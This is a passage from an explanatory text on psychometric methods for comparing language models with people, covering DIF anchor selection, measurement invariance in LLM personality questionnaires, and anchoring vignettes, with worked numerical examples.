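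In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) checked their anchors more thoroughly. They needed prompts that were equally hard to respond to safely in ten languages. They first tried purification, but it left no anchors because almost every prompt behaved differently in at least one language. So they dropped prompts that nearly all or almost none of the models handled safely, computed Lord's chi-square for each remaining prompt between English and each other language, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest average. Their model keeps these anchors' language-specific effects very close to, but not exactly, zero.

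Lord's test itself needs a common scale, so the researchers compared its ranking with those of two score-based tests. The rankings agreed only modestly, with correlations of 0.36 for logistic regression and 0.24 for Mantel-Haenszel. The anchors had less DIF than the other candidates, with a median logistic regression statistic of 20.0 against 51.8. But the regression found non-uniform DIF in the average anchor in three of the nine comparisons with English. Mantel-Haenszel worked badly because differences between languages left many score groups with too few respondents. About a third of its results were undefined, and most of the rest fell into the ETS class for large DIF.

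Zhang and colleagues also simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF, and counted how many of the 40 chosen anchors had it.

| Prompts with DIF | Random choice | DIF in both directions equally | Directions as estimated from the real data | DIF all in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
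| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

*Share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF in the simulations of Zhang and colleagues (random choice rounded)*

When half of the prompts had DIF in the same direction, the method did worse than choosing at random. The results are more encouraging in the condition based on the real data, but this condition is partly circular because its estimates come from a model that used the same anchors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the condition as a check of self-consistency.

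The choice of reference language also affects which prompts show the largest language-specific effects. The researchers replaced English with each of the other nine languages in turn and listed the 100 prompts with the largest effects each time. Two lists shared about 55 prompts on average, which is far more than chance would explain but still low enough that a prompt may rank high on one list because of the reference language used.

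Zhang and colleagues found that without their first filter, the selected anchors covered only a narrow range of difficulty. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026), which compares families of models, prevents this with a purification procedure that divides the items of each group into up to four levels of difficulty. It keeps the same fraction of items at each level, choosing those that differ least between families, so the anchors cover the whole range. But the procedure keeps at least one item at every level, so if all the difficult items in a group have DIF, at least one of them will still become an anchor.

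### Judges of summaries and simulated survey respondents

Some comparisons, such as correlations, need no anchor because they stay the same when the origin or unit of a scale changes. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 language models. They fitted a separate Rasch-type model to each group, allowing for how severe each rater was. The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37. The researchers also estimated how hard each summary was to judge, using the gap between its ratings and the fitted model's predictions. These estimates correlated at only 0.09 between the groups. No choice of anchor could reverse this result, but noise probably explains part of the low correlation, because each measure of difficulty for people averages only eight ratings.

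Cong and colleagues also report that checking a summary's facts was hard for models more often than for people (75% of cases against 51%), while judging its coherence was hard for models less often (35% against 57%). They called a case hard if its difficulty was above the median for its own group, so about half of all cases are hard in each group by definition. If factual checks are hard for models more often on this measure, other cases must be hard for them less often. The finding therefore shows how the two tasks compare with each other, but it cannot show that models find coherence easier to judge than people do.

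*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* used every item as an anchor. The researchers fixed the difficulties of 14 questions about computer and smartphone skills at the values estimated from 6,245 Korean adults, then placed the answers of 1,300 simulated personas on the same scale. The personas appeared more skilled than people by 2.4 logits on computers and 0.85 on mobile devices. The researchers also re-estimated the difficulties from the personas' answers, keeping only the average difficulty the same as for people. Scanning for malware was then about 1.8 logits harder for personas than for people on computers and 1.7 logits harder on mobile devices.

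These numbers allow a rough test of another anchor. If scanning for malware is the item that works alike in both groups, the personas' levels drop by the same 1.8 and 1.7 logits. The personas would then be only about 0.6 logits more skilled than people on computers and about 0.9 logits less skilled on mobile devices, which would reverse the second finding. Malware is one of seven items on each device, and one unusual item is more plausible than six, but this again assumes that most items work alike. The finding that malware differs from the other skills does not depend on the anchor.

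### Few models, and related ones

Most of these tests were designed for hundreds of independent respondents. The HarmBench comparison has 21 models in one group and 11 in the other. With groups that small, a prompt's odds ratio must reach about 4.3 to be significant in a single test, even under the best conditions, and must be higher still when all 398 prompts are tested at once. Large DIF on the ETS scale starts at an odds ratio of 1.9, so the tests would miss most prompts with large DIF. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.9 with 80% probability in a single test would take about 150 independent models in each group. A lack of flags in such a small comparison is therefore weak evidence that items work the same way in both groups.

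Related models cause the opposite error. If n respondents come in clusters of m, and respondents in the same cluster correlate at ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of 16 base models, changing only the settings that control how random the answers are. The estimated levels of configurations with the same base model correlated at 0.997. With an average of 3.8 configurations per base model, the formula gives 16, so for estimating levels the extra configurations added almost nothing. If the 20 runs of each chatbot in the study by Zeinfeld and colleagues correlated at 0.5, the 120 sets of answers would be worth about 11.

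Treating copies as independent makes chance differences look significant. In the worked example, suppose the 50 models in each score group were ten models with five identical copies each. The percentages and the odds ratio of 2.25 would stay the same, but the 95% interval would widen from 1.2–4.3 to 0.75–6.8, and the result would no longer be significant. Simulated cutoffs like those of Stewart and colleagues don't prevent this, because the simulations treat models as independent once their levels are known. The researchers warn that similarities among models from the same developer may have inflated the number of flags.

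Running the same models more times does not make up for having too few unrelated models. A researcher studying a single model can avoid part of this problem by estimating its answer probabilities from many runs and comparing them with those of a large sample of people. The result still depends on the items used to set the model's level.

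## Testing a whole questionnaire, and results for language models

Tests of single items assume that the items measure one construct in each group. If they don't, respondents have no common level to match on. Factor analysis tests this assumption for a whole questionnaire in steps, and passing each step allows a stronger comparison between the groups. When language models have answered human personality questionnaires, the comparison has usually failed at the first step, where the choice of anchor makes no difference.

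### The ladder of invariance

Suppose respondents rate how deceptive each of the five messages is from 0 to 10, instead of answering yes or no. The simplest factor model for one item is

x = d + aθ + e,

where x is the rating, θ the respondent's level, d the item's intercept, a its loading, and e everything else that affects the rating. The loading corresponds to the discrimination in the two-parameter model. It is the number of points by which the rating rises when the level rises by one. Questionnaires about several traits have several levels per respondent, called factors, and most items load on only one of them.

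Nobody observes the levels, but the model predicts things that researchers do observe. If the levels in a group have mean M and variance V, then

mean rating of an item = d + aM

covariance of items j and k = aⱼaₖV.

Multiple-group factor analysis fits the model to both groups at once and holds more and more of its parameters equal between them. In the table, p stands for people, m for models, and u for the variance of e.

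| Step | Requirement for every item | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Loads on the same factor in both groups | Whether the items group together in the same way |
| Metric | aₚ = aₘ | How widely levels vary, and how they relate to other variables |
| Scalar | aₚ = aₘ and dₚ = dₘ | Mean levels |
| Strict | aₚ = aₘ, dₚ = dₘ and uₚ = uₘ | Spread and correlations of raw scores |

*The four steps of measurement invariance*

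Equal loadings give both groups the same unit, but not the same origin. If only the loadings are equal, the groups' mean ratings of an item differ by

(dₘ − dₚ) + a(Mₘ − Mₚ),

which mixes uniform DIF with impact. Scalar invariance removes the first term, so any remaining difference comes from the levels. Strict invariance also requires the unexplained variation to be equal. If that variation is normally distributed, strict invariance is the same as Meredith's definition, because the level then determines the whole distribution of answers.

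The analyst fits the four models in order and checks whether each new set of restrictions makes the fit significantly worse. For the five messages, the metric step adds four restrictions because one of the five loadings sets the unit. The scalar step also adds four, since one intercept sets the origin, and the strict step adds five.

Analysts also report fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model reproduces the data than a model in which no items are related, and 1 is perfect. The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) is similar but penalizes complexity more. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the number of restrictions, and 0 is perfect. Common cutoffs for a good fit are at least 0.95 for CFI and TLI and at most 0.06 for RMSEA. As a rule of thumb, many analysts accept the next step on the ladder if the CFI drops by no more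 than 0.01.

### The reference indicator

Even the configural model needs a unit, so analysts usually set the loading of one item, the reference indicator, to 1 in both groups. That item is then an anchor, because the analysis assumes its loading is equal across groups and cannot test this. Many programs use the first item in the questionnaire by default, so a researcher may choose an anchor without knowing it.

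Suppose all five messages have a loading of 1 for people. For models, four of them also have a loading of 1, but the flattery has a loading of 2. The levels have a variance of 1 in both groups. If the flattery is the reference indicator, its loading is fixed at 1 for models too, which stretches the models' levels by a factor of 2. Their variance becomes 4 and the other four loadings become 0.5. The covariance between the plain lie and the white lie is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, the same as before, so the fit does not reveal the error. The researcher would report that strictness varies far more among models than among people, and that four messages with no DIF are only half as informative about models.

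A reference indicator that barely relates to the construct in one group does more damage. If flattery's true loading for models were 0.1, setting it to 1 would reduce the variance of the models' levels to 0.01 and raise the other loadings to 10. With real data, these estimates would also be very unstable.

The test of all loadings together gives the same result whichever item is the reference, just as the overall test of the Innsbruck exam did not depend on an anchor. The choice of reference item matters when that test fails and the researcher wants to know which items caused the failure. Setting the variance of the levels to 1 in both groups, instead of fixing a loading, only replaces the assumption about an item with the assumption that strictness varies as much among models as among people.

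### Partial invariance

Real questionnaires seldom pass the scalar step in full. Under partial invariance, the analyst lets the parameters of some items differ between groups and holds those of the others equal. The items held equal are the anchors, and the analyst can check them against one another only if there are at least two.

Suppose models and people have the same mean level and all loadings are 1, but the models' intercepts are 1 point higher on the white lie and the flattery. After the analyst frees those two intercepts, the other three messages correctly show no difference in level. But the average raw rating over all five messages is still 0.4 points higher for models. Partial invariance therefore lets analysts compare estimated levels but not raw scores, which most studies of language models report.

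Analysts often use modification indices to decide which items to free. These indices estimate how much the fit would improve if they dropped a restriction. Analysts free the item with the largest index, refit the model, and repeat. This is a form of purification, and it can free the invariant items when most of the items shift together. Alignment and approximate invariance don't require analysts to specify which items to free, but they need their own assumptions about the pattern of DIF.

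### Failing to find a difference

A non-significant test at each step may only mean that the sample was small, though it is often reported as proof of invariance. Suppose the researcher knows the level of every person and model, an item's unexplained variation has a standard deviation of 1, and its intercept is 0.3 higher for models. With 50 people and 50 independent models, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.2, so the test detects it only about a third of the time.

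An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and concludes that the item is equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. In the example, the interval extends 0.33 on either side of the estimate, so no result could demonstrate equivalence with a margin of 0.3. If the true difference were zero, the researcher would need about 190 independent respondents per group to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. Analysts can test a whole step of the ladder in the same way, by calculating the largest misfit compatible with the data and deciding whether that would be tolerable.

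Choosing the margin requires judging the consequences of a difference. A developer might accept an intercept difference that changes one moderation decision in a thousand, but not one that changes one in twenty. An equivalence test also assumes that the anchors are invariant, so if the reference indicator has DIF, the test may lead the developer to treat the wrong items as equivalent.

### Personality questionnaires

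Two studies tried to compare people and language models with factor analysis, but neither got past the configural step. The earlier one, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now old models. It used questionnaires on the Big Five, the broad traits into which psychologists commonly divide personality, such as extraversion and agreeableness.

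Sühr and colleagues first compared the models with 1,015,342 people on a 50-item questionnaire answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Some items are reversed. For example, agreeing with a reversed item might count toward introversion rather than extraversion. The researchers recoded the reversed items so that high scores meant the same thing on every item, then subtracted their average from the average of the regular items. Someone who answers consistently scores about 0, and a program that always strongly agrees scores 4. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of people's, which is suggestive but not significant. The other two models were significantly outside the human range.

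For the factor analysis, the researchers used the 60-item BFI-2 and collected 100 completed questionnaires per model in each of three settings. In two settings, the model answered as 100 different personas, either with each item in a new conversation or with all items in one. In the third, the researchers used no personas but fixed the first answer at one of the five options and let the model answer the other 59 items. Without personas or a fixed first answer, the answers varied too little to analyze.

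In human data, the items form five clear blocks, one per trait. None of the language models produced these blocks in any setting. The table shows how well three versions of the human model fitted when personas answered all items in one conversation.

| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three subscales per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.32 / 0.39 |
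| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 / 0.10 | 0.39 / 0.15 | 0.36 / 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 / 0.13 | 0.55 / 0.25 | 0.58 / 0.12 |
| People | 0.79 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.09 | 0.71 / 0.07 |

*CFI / RMSEA in the study by Sühr and colleagues. The first two columns are averages over the five traits. The human figures in the last column come from the 50-item questionnaire.*

The human answers also miss the cutoffs in every column, so missing them does not by itself distinguish language models from people. With one factor per trait, GPT-4's answers fit as well as people's do. Splitting each trait into subscales, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, brings the human fit close to acceptable but makes GPT-4's much worse. A factor model that contains the simpler one as a special case should not fit that much worse, so either the two were not nested or the estimation had problems. Fit indices also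 tend to look worse with 100 respondents and 60 items than with large samples. The missing blocks are therefore stronger evidence than the exact figures.

In the later study, *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the United Kingdom. They also gave both questionnaires to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, about 400 times per model, and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, covers six personality traits. The other has 42 items on "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

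The expected six-factor model fitted the human answers to the HEXACO-60 only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75 and an RMSEA of 0.07. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it produced correlations between factors that were larger than 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 the estimation did not converge. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. When Peereboom and colleagues let the data determine the factors, the human factors were close to the expected ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reversed items, as if their answers depended more on the direction of the wording than on the topic.

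A comparison of average scores would not have shown any of this. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and on rage at being denied what one feels entitled to, which a developer might have taken as a safety warning. But its honesty and humility scores rose with its cruelty scores (a correlation of 0.40), while among people the correlation was −0.33. For GPT-4 the correlation was −0.22, the direction psychologists expect, so a researcher could have cited it as evidence that the questionnaire works for that model, even though GPT-4's answers had no sensible factor structure.

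If one model is like one person, its repeated runs differ mostly by noise, so a failed factor analysis of those runs is weak evidence that the model lacks a trait. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the dark traits should still correlate negatively with honesty. That does not follow, because random fluctuations within one respondent need not resemble stable differences between respondents.

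Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, avoided this objection by testing 244 models from 49 families. They first checked whether the content of the items in five Big Five questionnaires was suitable, and found that items adapted for language models could be adequate, but the original human items were not. They then gave the best questionnaire to all the models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92.

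This result fits a finding by Plisiecki and colleagues. Across 45 questionnaires, they found a single dimension that partly reflected socially desirable answering. If some models present themselves more favorably than others on everything, their scores on all desirable traits rise together. Zierahn and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that training models to follow instructions moved scores toward desirable traits.

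The failure also occurs outside the Big Five. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) tested six models with a questionnaire on four styles of humor and reports that none of them reproduced the four styles. Subsamples of the human participants closely resembled one another, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation.

### Why a better anchor cannot help

Neither Sühr and colleagues nor Peereboom and colleagues went on to test metric or scalar invariance. If the human structure doesn't fit the models' answers, holding its loadings equal across groups can only make the fit worse, and the estimates would have no clear meaning.

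The five messages show why no anchor could rescue such a comparison. Suppose people's ratings depend on one factor, strictness, but models judge false statements about the world separately from false displays of feeling. For models, the plain lie and the forged quotation correlate at 0.5, as do the white lie and the flattery, but every correlation between the two pairs is 0.1. If a single factor lay behind all four messages, then

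r(plain lie, forged quotation) × r(white lie, flattery) = r(plain lie, white lie) × r(forged quotation, flattery),

because both sides would be the product of the same four standardized loadings. Here the left side is 0.25 and the right side 0.01. Correlations need no anchor, so the two sides stay unequal whichever message the researcher chooses.

The researcher could still compare the groups on only the plain lie and the forged quotation, using one of them as the anchor. But the comparison would cover a narrower concept, and two items are too few to test whether they form a factor.

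Unused answer options cause a more limited failure of the same kind. On the computer skills questions in *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, people chose the lowest of four options in 21.5% of their answers and simulated personas in 0.18%. On three items no persona chose it, and the four-option model could not be estimated from the personas' answers. A test developer with only those answers would merge the two lowest options, although the human answers support keeping them apart. The personas' answers also give no estimate of where personas pass from the lowest option to the next, so that point can't be compared with the human value.

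### Answers that fit together too well

When models answer as particular people, the human structure sometimes appears, but in exaggerated form. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports that the factors of a work performance questionnaire also appeared in the models' answers. On all four questionnaires in the study, however, a general factor across all items accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the shared variance than it did among people. The models also tended to merge subscales that are distinct in people's answers.

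The same study also shows how easily two factor structures can look alike. Researchers often compare loadings with a congruence coefficient, which is 1 if the two sets are proportional. On a 17-item questionnaire about engagement at work, the models' average congruence with people was 0.859, compared with 0.764 for random structures. The coefficient can also be high when individual loadings differ greatly. If four items all have loadings of 0.7 for people, and 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5 for models, the congruence is 0.96, even though metric invariance would fail badly.

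Political attitudes show the same exaggeration. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, on 52 items. The personas' attitudes were substantially more tightly connected than the respondents', so one opinion better predicted the rest.

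One explanation is that a model gives the most typical answer for a persona and leaves out much of the individual variation. Suppose an item has variance 1 among people, of which 0.36 comes from the construct and 0.64 from everything else. Two such items correlate at 0.36. If a model reproduces the construct perfectly but only half of the remaining variance, each item's variance falls to 0.68 and the correlation rises to 0.36/0.68 = 0.53. The loadings and intercepts are still the same as for people, so only strict invariance fails and a researcher could still compare mean levels.

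This is probably not the whole explanation. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, 14 models used the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale to predict their answers on six others. The predictions reproduced the pattern of correlations between scales, but the correlations were stronger than those in the human data, even after the human correlations were corrected for measurement error. The models seem to have learned which traits go together but to overstate how closely.

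Giving a model richer information about each person does not necessarily make it reproduce a questionnaire's structure. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* found that models given interviews with the respondents matched the trends for individual items but not the structure. The largest discrepancies were on negatively worded questions, similar to the trouble with reversed items in the personality studies.

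### What a structural failure means

A failed factor analysis may show that the questionnaire is unsuitable, not that the construct is missing. An item about feeling comfortable at parties has no obvious meaning for a language model, and Zierahn and colleagues' finding that the original items were inadequate in content supports this view. The habit of agreeing with everything could also disguise a structure that is otherwise human. The developers of the BFI-2 handle that habit in people by adding a factor for it:

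x = d + aθ + bA + e,

where A is the respondent's tendency to agree and b is positive for regular and reversed items alike. With this factor the human answers fit acceptably or nearly so. Sühr and colleagues tried it on the models' answers too, but the calculation did not converge in any setting, so the explanation remains possible without having been confirmed.

The answer format may also matter. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, models' answers differed most from people's on a questionnaire with a seven-point scale. No other questionnaire used that scale, so the researchers could not tell whether the scale or the topic was responsible.

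Other methods have produced more coherent results. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that analyzed the values models expressed in free text instead of their ratings, and largely recovered the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's circular arrangement of human values. Another study it describes added detailed scenarios with a choice of actions to the usual abstract statements. The models' agreeableness scores then correlated strongly and negatively with their scores for dark traits, as theory predicts.

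Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether 11 recent models' descriptions of themselves predict their behavior in four tasks. Big Five scores did not predict it as well as they do in people. Answers to questions about the model's intention to perform the specific action did, when the model gave them in the same conversation as the task. In separate conversations, the agreement disappeared for behavior that depends on context. Assigning personas made the self-descriptions more stable but did not make behavior match them. Part of the earlier failure therefore came from the choice of questionnaire, but even a suitable one may measure something that lasts only for one conversation.

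The opposing view is that human traits are the wrong thing to look for. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, compared models' answers with six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the models fully meet none of them. In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues compare a personality score for a language model to the number a heart monitor displays when strapped to a robot arm, which has no pulse. They call for tests designed for AI systems, starting from how those systems actually differ. Researchers would need a representative sample of systems, which is hard to find when new models appear so quickly. But they could run experiments that are impossible with people, such as training models on the same material before testing them.

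*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* shows what such constructs might look like. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models, which they interpreted as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and sensitivity to harm that depends on context.

These tests can improve comparisons between models, but they don't show whether a model shares a human concept. For that, people and models must respond to the same cases. If a factor such as refusal strictness has no counterpart among people, there is no human scale to anchor it to.

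The personality studies also give only indirect evidence about concepts, because respondents to a personality questionnaire describe themselves, and its factors reflect how they differ from one another. A model could understand perfectly what people mean by "extraverted" but have no stable level of extraversion, and its answers would then fail the configural test. The experiment with 272 people suggests that models know a good deal about how human traits relate. The deception ratings avoid this problem because both groups judge the same messages, although a factor analysis of the ratings would still need models that differ in strictness.

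### Whether a fair comparison requires invariance

Some psychometricians deny that groups must pass the scalar step, even partially, before researchers compare them. They argue that invariance is one way to define a fair comparison, and that researchers can instead define the construct by a fixed set of items. Economists measure inflation in a similar way. The prices of bread and rent rise at different rates, but the average over a fixed basket of goods is still meaningful. On this view, if models rate the five messages 0.4 points higher than people on average, that is a real difference in how they judge these messages, whichever items produce it. Removing items with DIF could remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

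A related argument is that scores are useful if they predict something, whether or not invariance holds. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues applied that standard to tests of sexism, racism and morality in 17 models. The scores were moderately stable when the items and prompts varied. But according to Sühr and colleagues' summary, the models' ranking by test score did not match their ranking by behavior in related tasks, so these tests fail by this standard too.

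Benchmarks are more reliable when researchers use them only to rank models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks have driven progress because rankings of models tend to carry over to new data. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, the accuracy scores changed but the order of the models stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept his view for models trained on the same data. They doubt that it extends to comparisons with people, who learned from different experience, so a model that beats people on one task may not beat them on a similar one.

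The argument from a fixed basket is sound as long as the basket represents the cases that matter. In the example, models rate two of the five messages 1 point higher than people do and agree on the rest, so the average difference is 0.4. If four of the five messages had been white lies and flattery, like those two, the difference would have been 0.8. A developer who knows the mix of messages a system will handle can use the average without an anchor. But the average doesn't show whether models have a different concept of deception or apply the human one more strictly.

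## Choosing anchors for their content

Statistical selection can distinguish a different concept from a stricter one only with an assumption about the pattern of DIF. A researcher can instead use an item's content to argue that both groups will treat it alike. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, consider this approach important but object that it leaves unexplained how the experts who designate the anchors know that those anchors work.

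### How well experts foresee DIF

Testing organizations ask reviewers to remove unfair content before an item is used and to explain any DIF that appears afterward. According to Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, these explanations are often confusing or inconclusive. A possible reason comes from their own study of 42,180 English and mathematics items that US students in grades 3 to 11 answered between 2013 and 2023. The item writers had followed fairness guidelines, and only 6% of the items had moderate or large DIF between girls and boys. The low rate may mean that the guidelines work, but the study had no comparison set of items written without them.

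Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict each item's DIF from its text alone, then tested it on items it had not seen. The predictions explained 32% of the variance in DIF between girls and boys, and between 4% and 20% in the other seven comparisons. The lowest figure, for Native American and white students, is weak evidence about how well text predicts DIF, because those DIF estimates were mostly noise. Their typical standard error (0.47) was larger than their standard deviation (0.40). Noise can't explain why the text predicted only 8% of the variance for English learners. Those estimates had a standard deviation of 0.89 and a typical standard error of 0.37, so roughly 1 − 0.37²/0.89², or 83%, of their variance was real. Part of the reason may be that the model did not see the reading passages that went with 37% of the items.

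Maeda and Lu also calculated which words drove the predictions. A reviewer might have foreseen some of them. The names John and Karen tended to go with DIF in favor of white students, and the phrase "dog walks" with DIF in favor of students without disabilities. But many influential words, such as "summarize" and "equation", were ordinary vocabulary for the subject being tested. "Summarize" is typical of writing tasks, which favored girls. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls write better than boys with the same total score. If so, those boys must do better on the other items. Because the other items make up most of the test, they serve as the anchor, and the analysis flags the writing items even though a reviewer would find no flaw in them.

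The same could happen with the white lie. Its wording may be clear, and the DIF may come from how models treat well-meant falsehoods in general. Reviewers should therefore ask what an item requires besides the construct, and whether the groups differ on that. They should also commit to their judgments before seeing any answers, which the chemistry experts who compared chatbots with students did not do.

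### Covering the whole test

Testing organizations also use anchors to link this year's test to last year's. They repeat some items, use them to estimate how much the students have changed, and attribute any remaining difference in scores to the difficulty of the new test. *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test Grade 3* (Geisinger, Foley and colleagues, 2007) cites the usual rule that anchors should represent the whole test proportionally in content and statistical properties.

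Suppose 60% of a reading test is about stories and 40% is about factual texts. This year's students are 0.5 logits better than last year's on factual texts and no better on stories, so they have improved by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 logits on average. If all the anchors are about factual texts, the students seem to have improved by 0.5, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the new test is 0.3 harder than last year's. If all the anchors are about stories, the students seem not to have improved. Anchors in the same 60:40 mix as the test give the correct 0.2.

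Choosing anchors in proportion to a questionnaire's content suits a total score, but it can obscure where two concepts differ. Suppose half of a long deception questionnaire covers false statements of fact and half covers misrepresented feelings, and models are 0.6 logits harsher than people on the second half only. Proportional anchors would put the models' overall harshness at 0.3 logits, so the factual items would appear to have DIF of −0.3 and the others 0.3. The researcher would see that the two halves differ, but not that models judge false statements exactly as people do.

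To find that out, the researcher would have to argue that false statements are common ground and use only false statements as anchors. The anchors should still vary in everything that isn't supposed to matter, such as topic, length and sender. If every anchor were a lie about where someone was last night, any peculiarity in how models judge alibis would shift the whole scale.

### Anchoring vignettes

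An anchor can also be a description that every respondent rates. King and colleagues developed this method for surveys in which people use the same answer options differently. They quote the economist Amartya Sen on Kerala, where people live longer than in any other Indian state but report the most illness, and Bihar, which has poor medical care but where people report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. Taken literally, these answers would make Bihar the healthiest of the three places.

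In King and colleagues' method, respondents rate themselves and then several fictional people described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so if two respondents rate one differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale, apart from random error.

Suppose a person and a language model rate their own honesty from 0 to 10, and also rate three fictional people.

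| | Person's rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Carl, who forges quotations | 1 | 5 |
| Ben, who makes promises he does not intend to keep | 4 | 7 |
| Ana, who tells white lies | 7 | 9 |
| Self | 5 | 6 |

*Invented ratings of honesty*

The model rates itself higher than the person does themselves, but it also rates everyone in the vignettes higher. It places itself between Carl and Ben, while the person is between Ben and Ana. Relative to the vignettes, the person therefore gives themselves a higher honesty rating than the model gives itself.

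The simplest correction records only this position. Three vignettes create seven positions, from 1 (below the lowest vignette) to 7 (above the highest), with even numbers for ties with a vignette. The person is at 5 and the model is at 3. The correction uses only the order of the ratings, so it works even if respondents stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

If respondents differ only in the origin and unit of their scales, two vignettes are enough to calculate a corrected level:

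(y − z₁)/(z₂ − z₁),

where y is the self-rating and z₁ and z₂ are the ratings of the two vignettes. With Carl and Ana as the vignettes, the person's level is (5 − 1)/(7 − 1) = 0.67 and the model's is (6 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0.25. The third vignette provides a check. The same formula puts Ben at 0.5 for both respondents, as it should if they see him the same way.

Asking everyone to rate every vignette is expensive, so King and colleagues also developed a statistical model that needs vignette ratings from only a sample of respondents. It assumes that the thresholds between answer options depend on known characteristics, such as a respondent's country. The analyst estimates the thresholds using the vignette ratings and then corrects everyone's self-ratings for them. Without vignettes, the analyst could hardly tell whether people in different countries have different levels of what is being measured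 or different thresholds.

### China and Mexico

King and colleagues tried the method on political efficacy, the feeling of having a say in government. Their five vignettes describe people without clean drinking water. They range from Alison, whose neighbors support an opposition candidate who is about to win, to Moses, who cannot vote and suffers in silence. In June 2002, 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones rated how much say they and the fictional people had, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".

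In the raw self-ratings, Mexican respondents reported less say than Chinese respondents, but the order reversed after the correction. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses.

The corrected order is much more plausible. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election widely considered free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. But the study had no independent measure of each respondent's influence, so this general knowledge is the main evidence that the correction worked. The vignettes also define what the scale measures, so the result covers only influence through elections.

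### What vignettes assume

The method assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that each respondent uses the answer options the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. It fails if, for example, respondents who feel inferior require more influence to rate themselves as having "a lot of say" than to rate Alison that way. Vignette equivalence means that all respondents see the same level of the measured concept in each vignette, apart from random error. It fails if some readers think the vignettes are about elections and others think they are about personal connections.

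How respondents order the vignettes partly tests equivalence. By one count, only 8% of respondents in King and colleagues' study rated them without violating the expected order. If ties count as violations, this figure is less alarming, because a respondent rating five vignettes with five answer options can avoid ties only by using each option once. When a respondent's ratings contain ties or reversals, King and colleagues' simple correction may give only a range of possible positions for that respondent. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* gives methods for evaluating vignettes and choosing the most informative ones.

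Two groups can rank the vignettes in exactly the same order and still understand them differently. If Chinese readers credited every person in the vignettes with somewhat more influence than Mexican readers did, both groups would still produce the same ranking. The correction would wrongly adjust for this difference in understanding as if it were a difference in scale use.

*Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* uses vignettes to measure how differently people in nine European countries use a political scale, and to find the countries whose respondents stand out. This comparison of vignette ratings requires equivalence, and applying the result to how people place themselves also requires response consistency.

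Testing response consistency requires an independent measure of the respondent's level, which may be easier to get for a model than for a person. For example, a researcher could check a model's rating of its own honesty by counting the false statements it makes in hundreds of recorded tasks.

Models may not use a rating scale the same way for themselves as for people in vignettes. Plisiecki and colleagues found that models differ in how readily they attribute experiences to themselves. A model trained to deny having feelings might rate its own patience very low but rate a patient person in a vignette just as people do, in which case the vignettes would not correct its self-rating.

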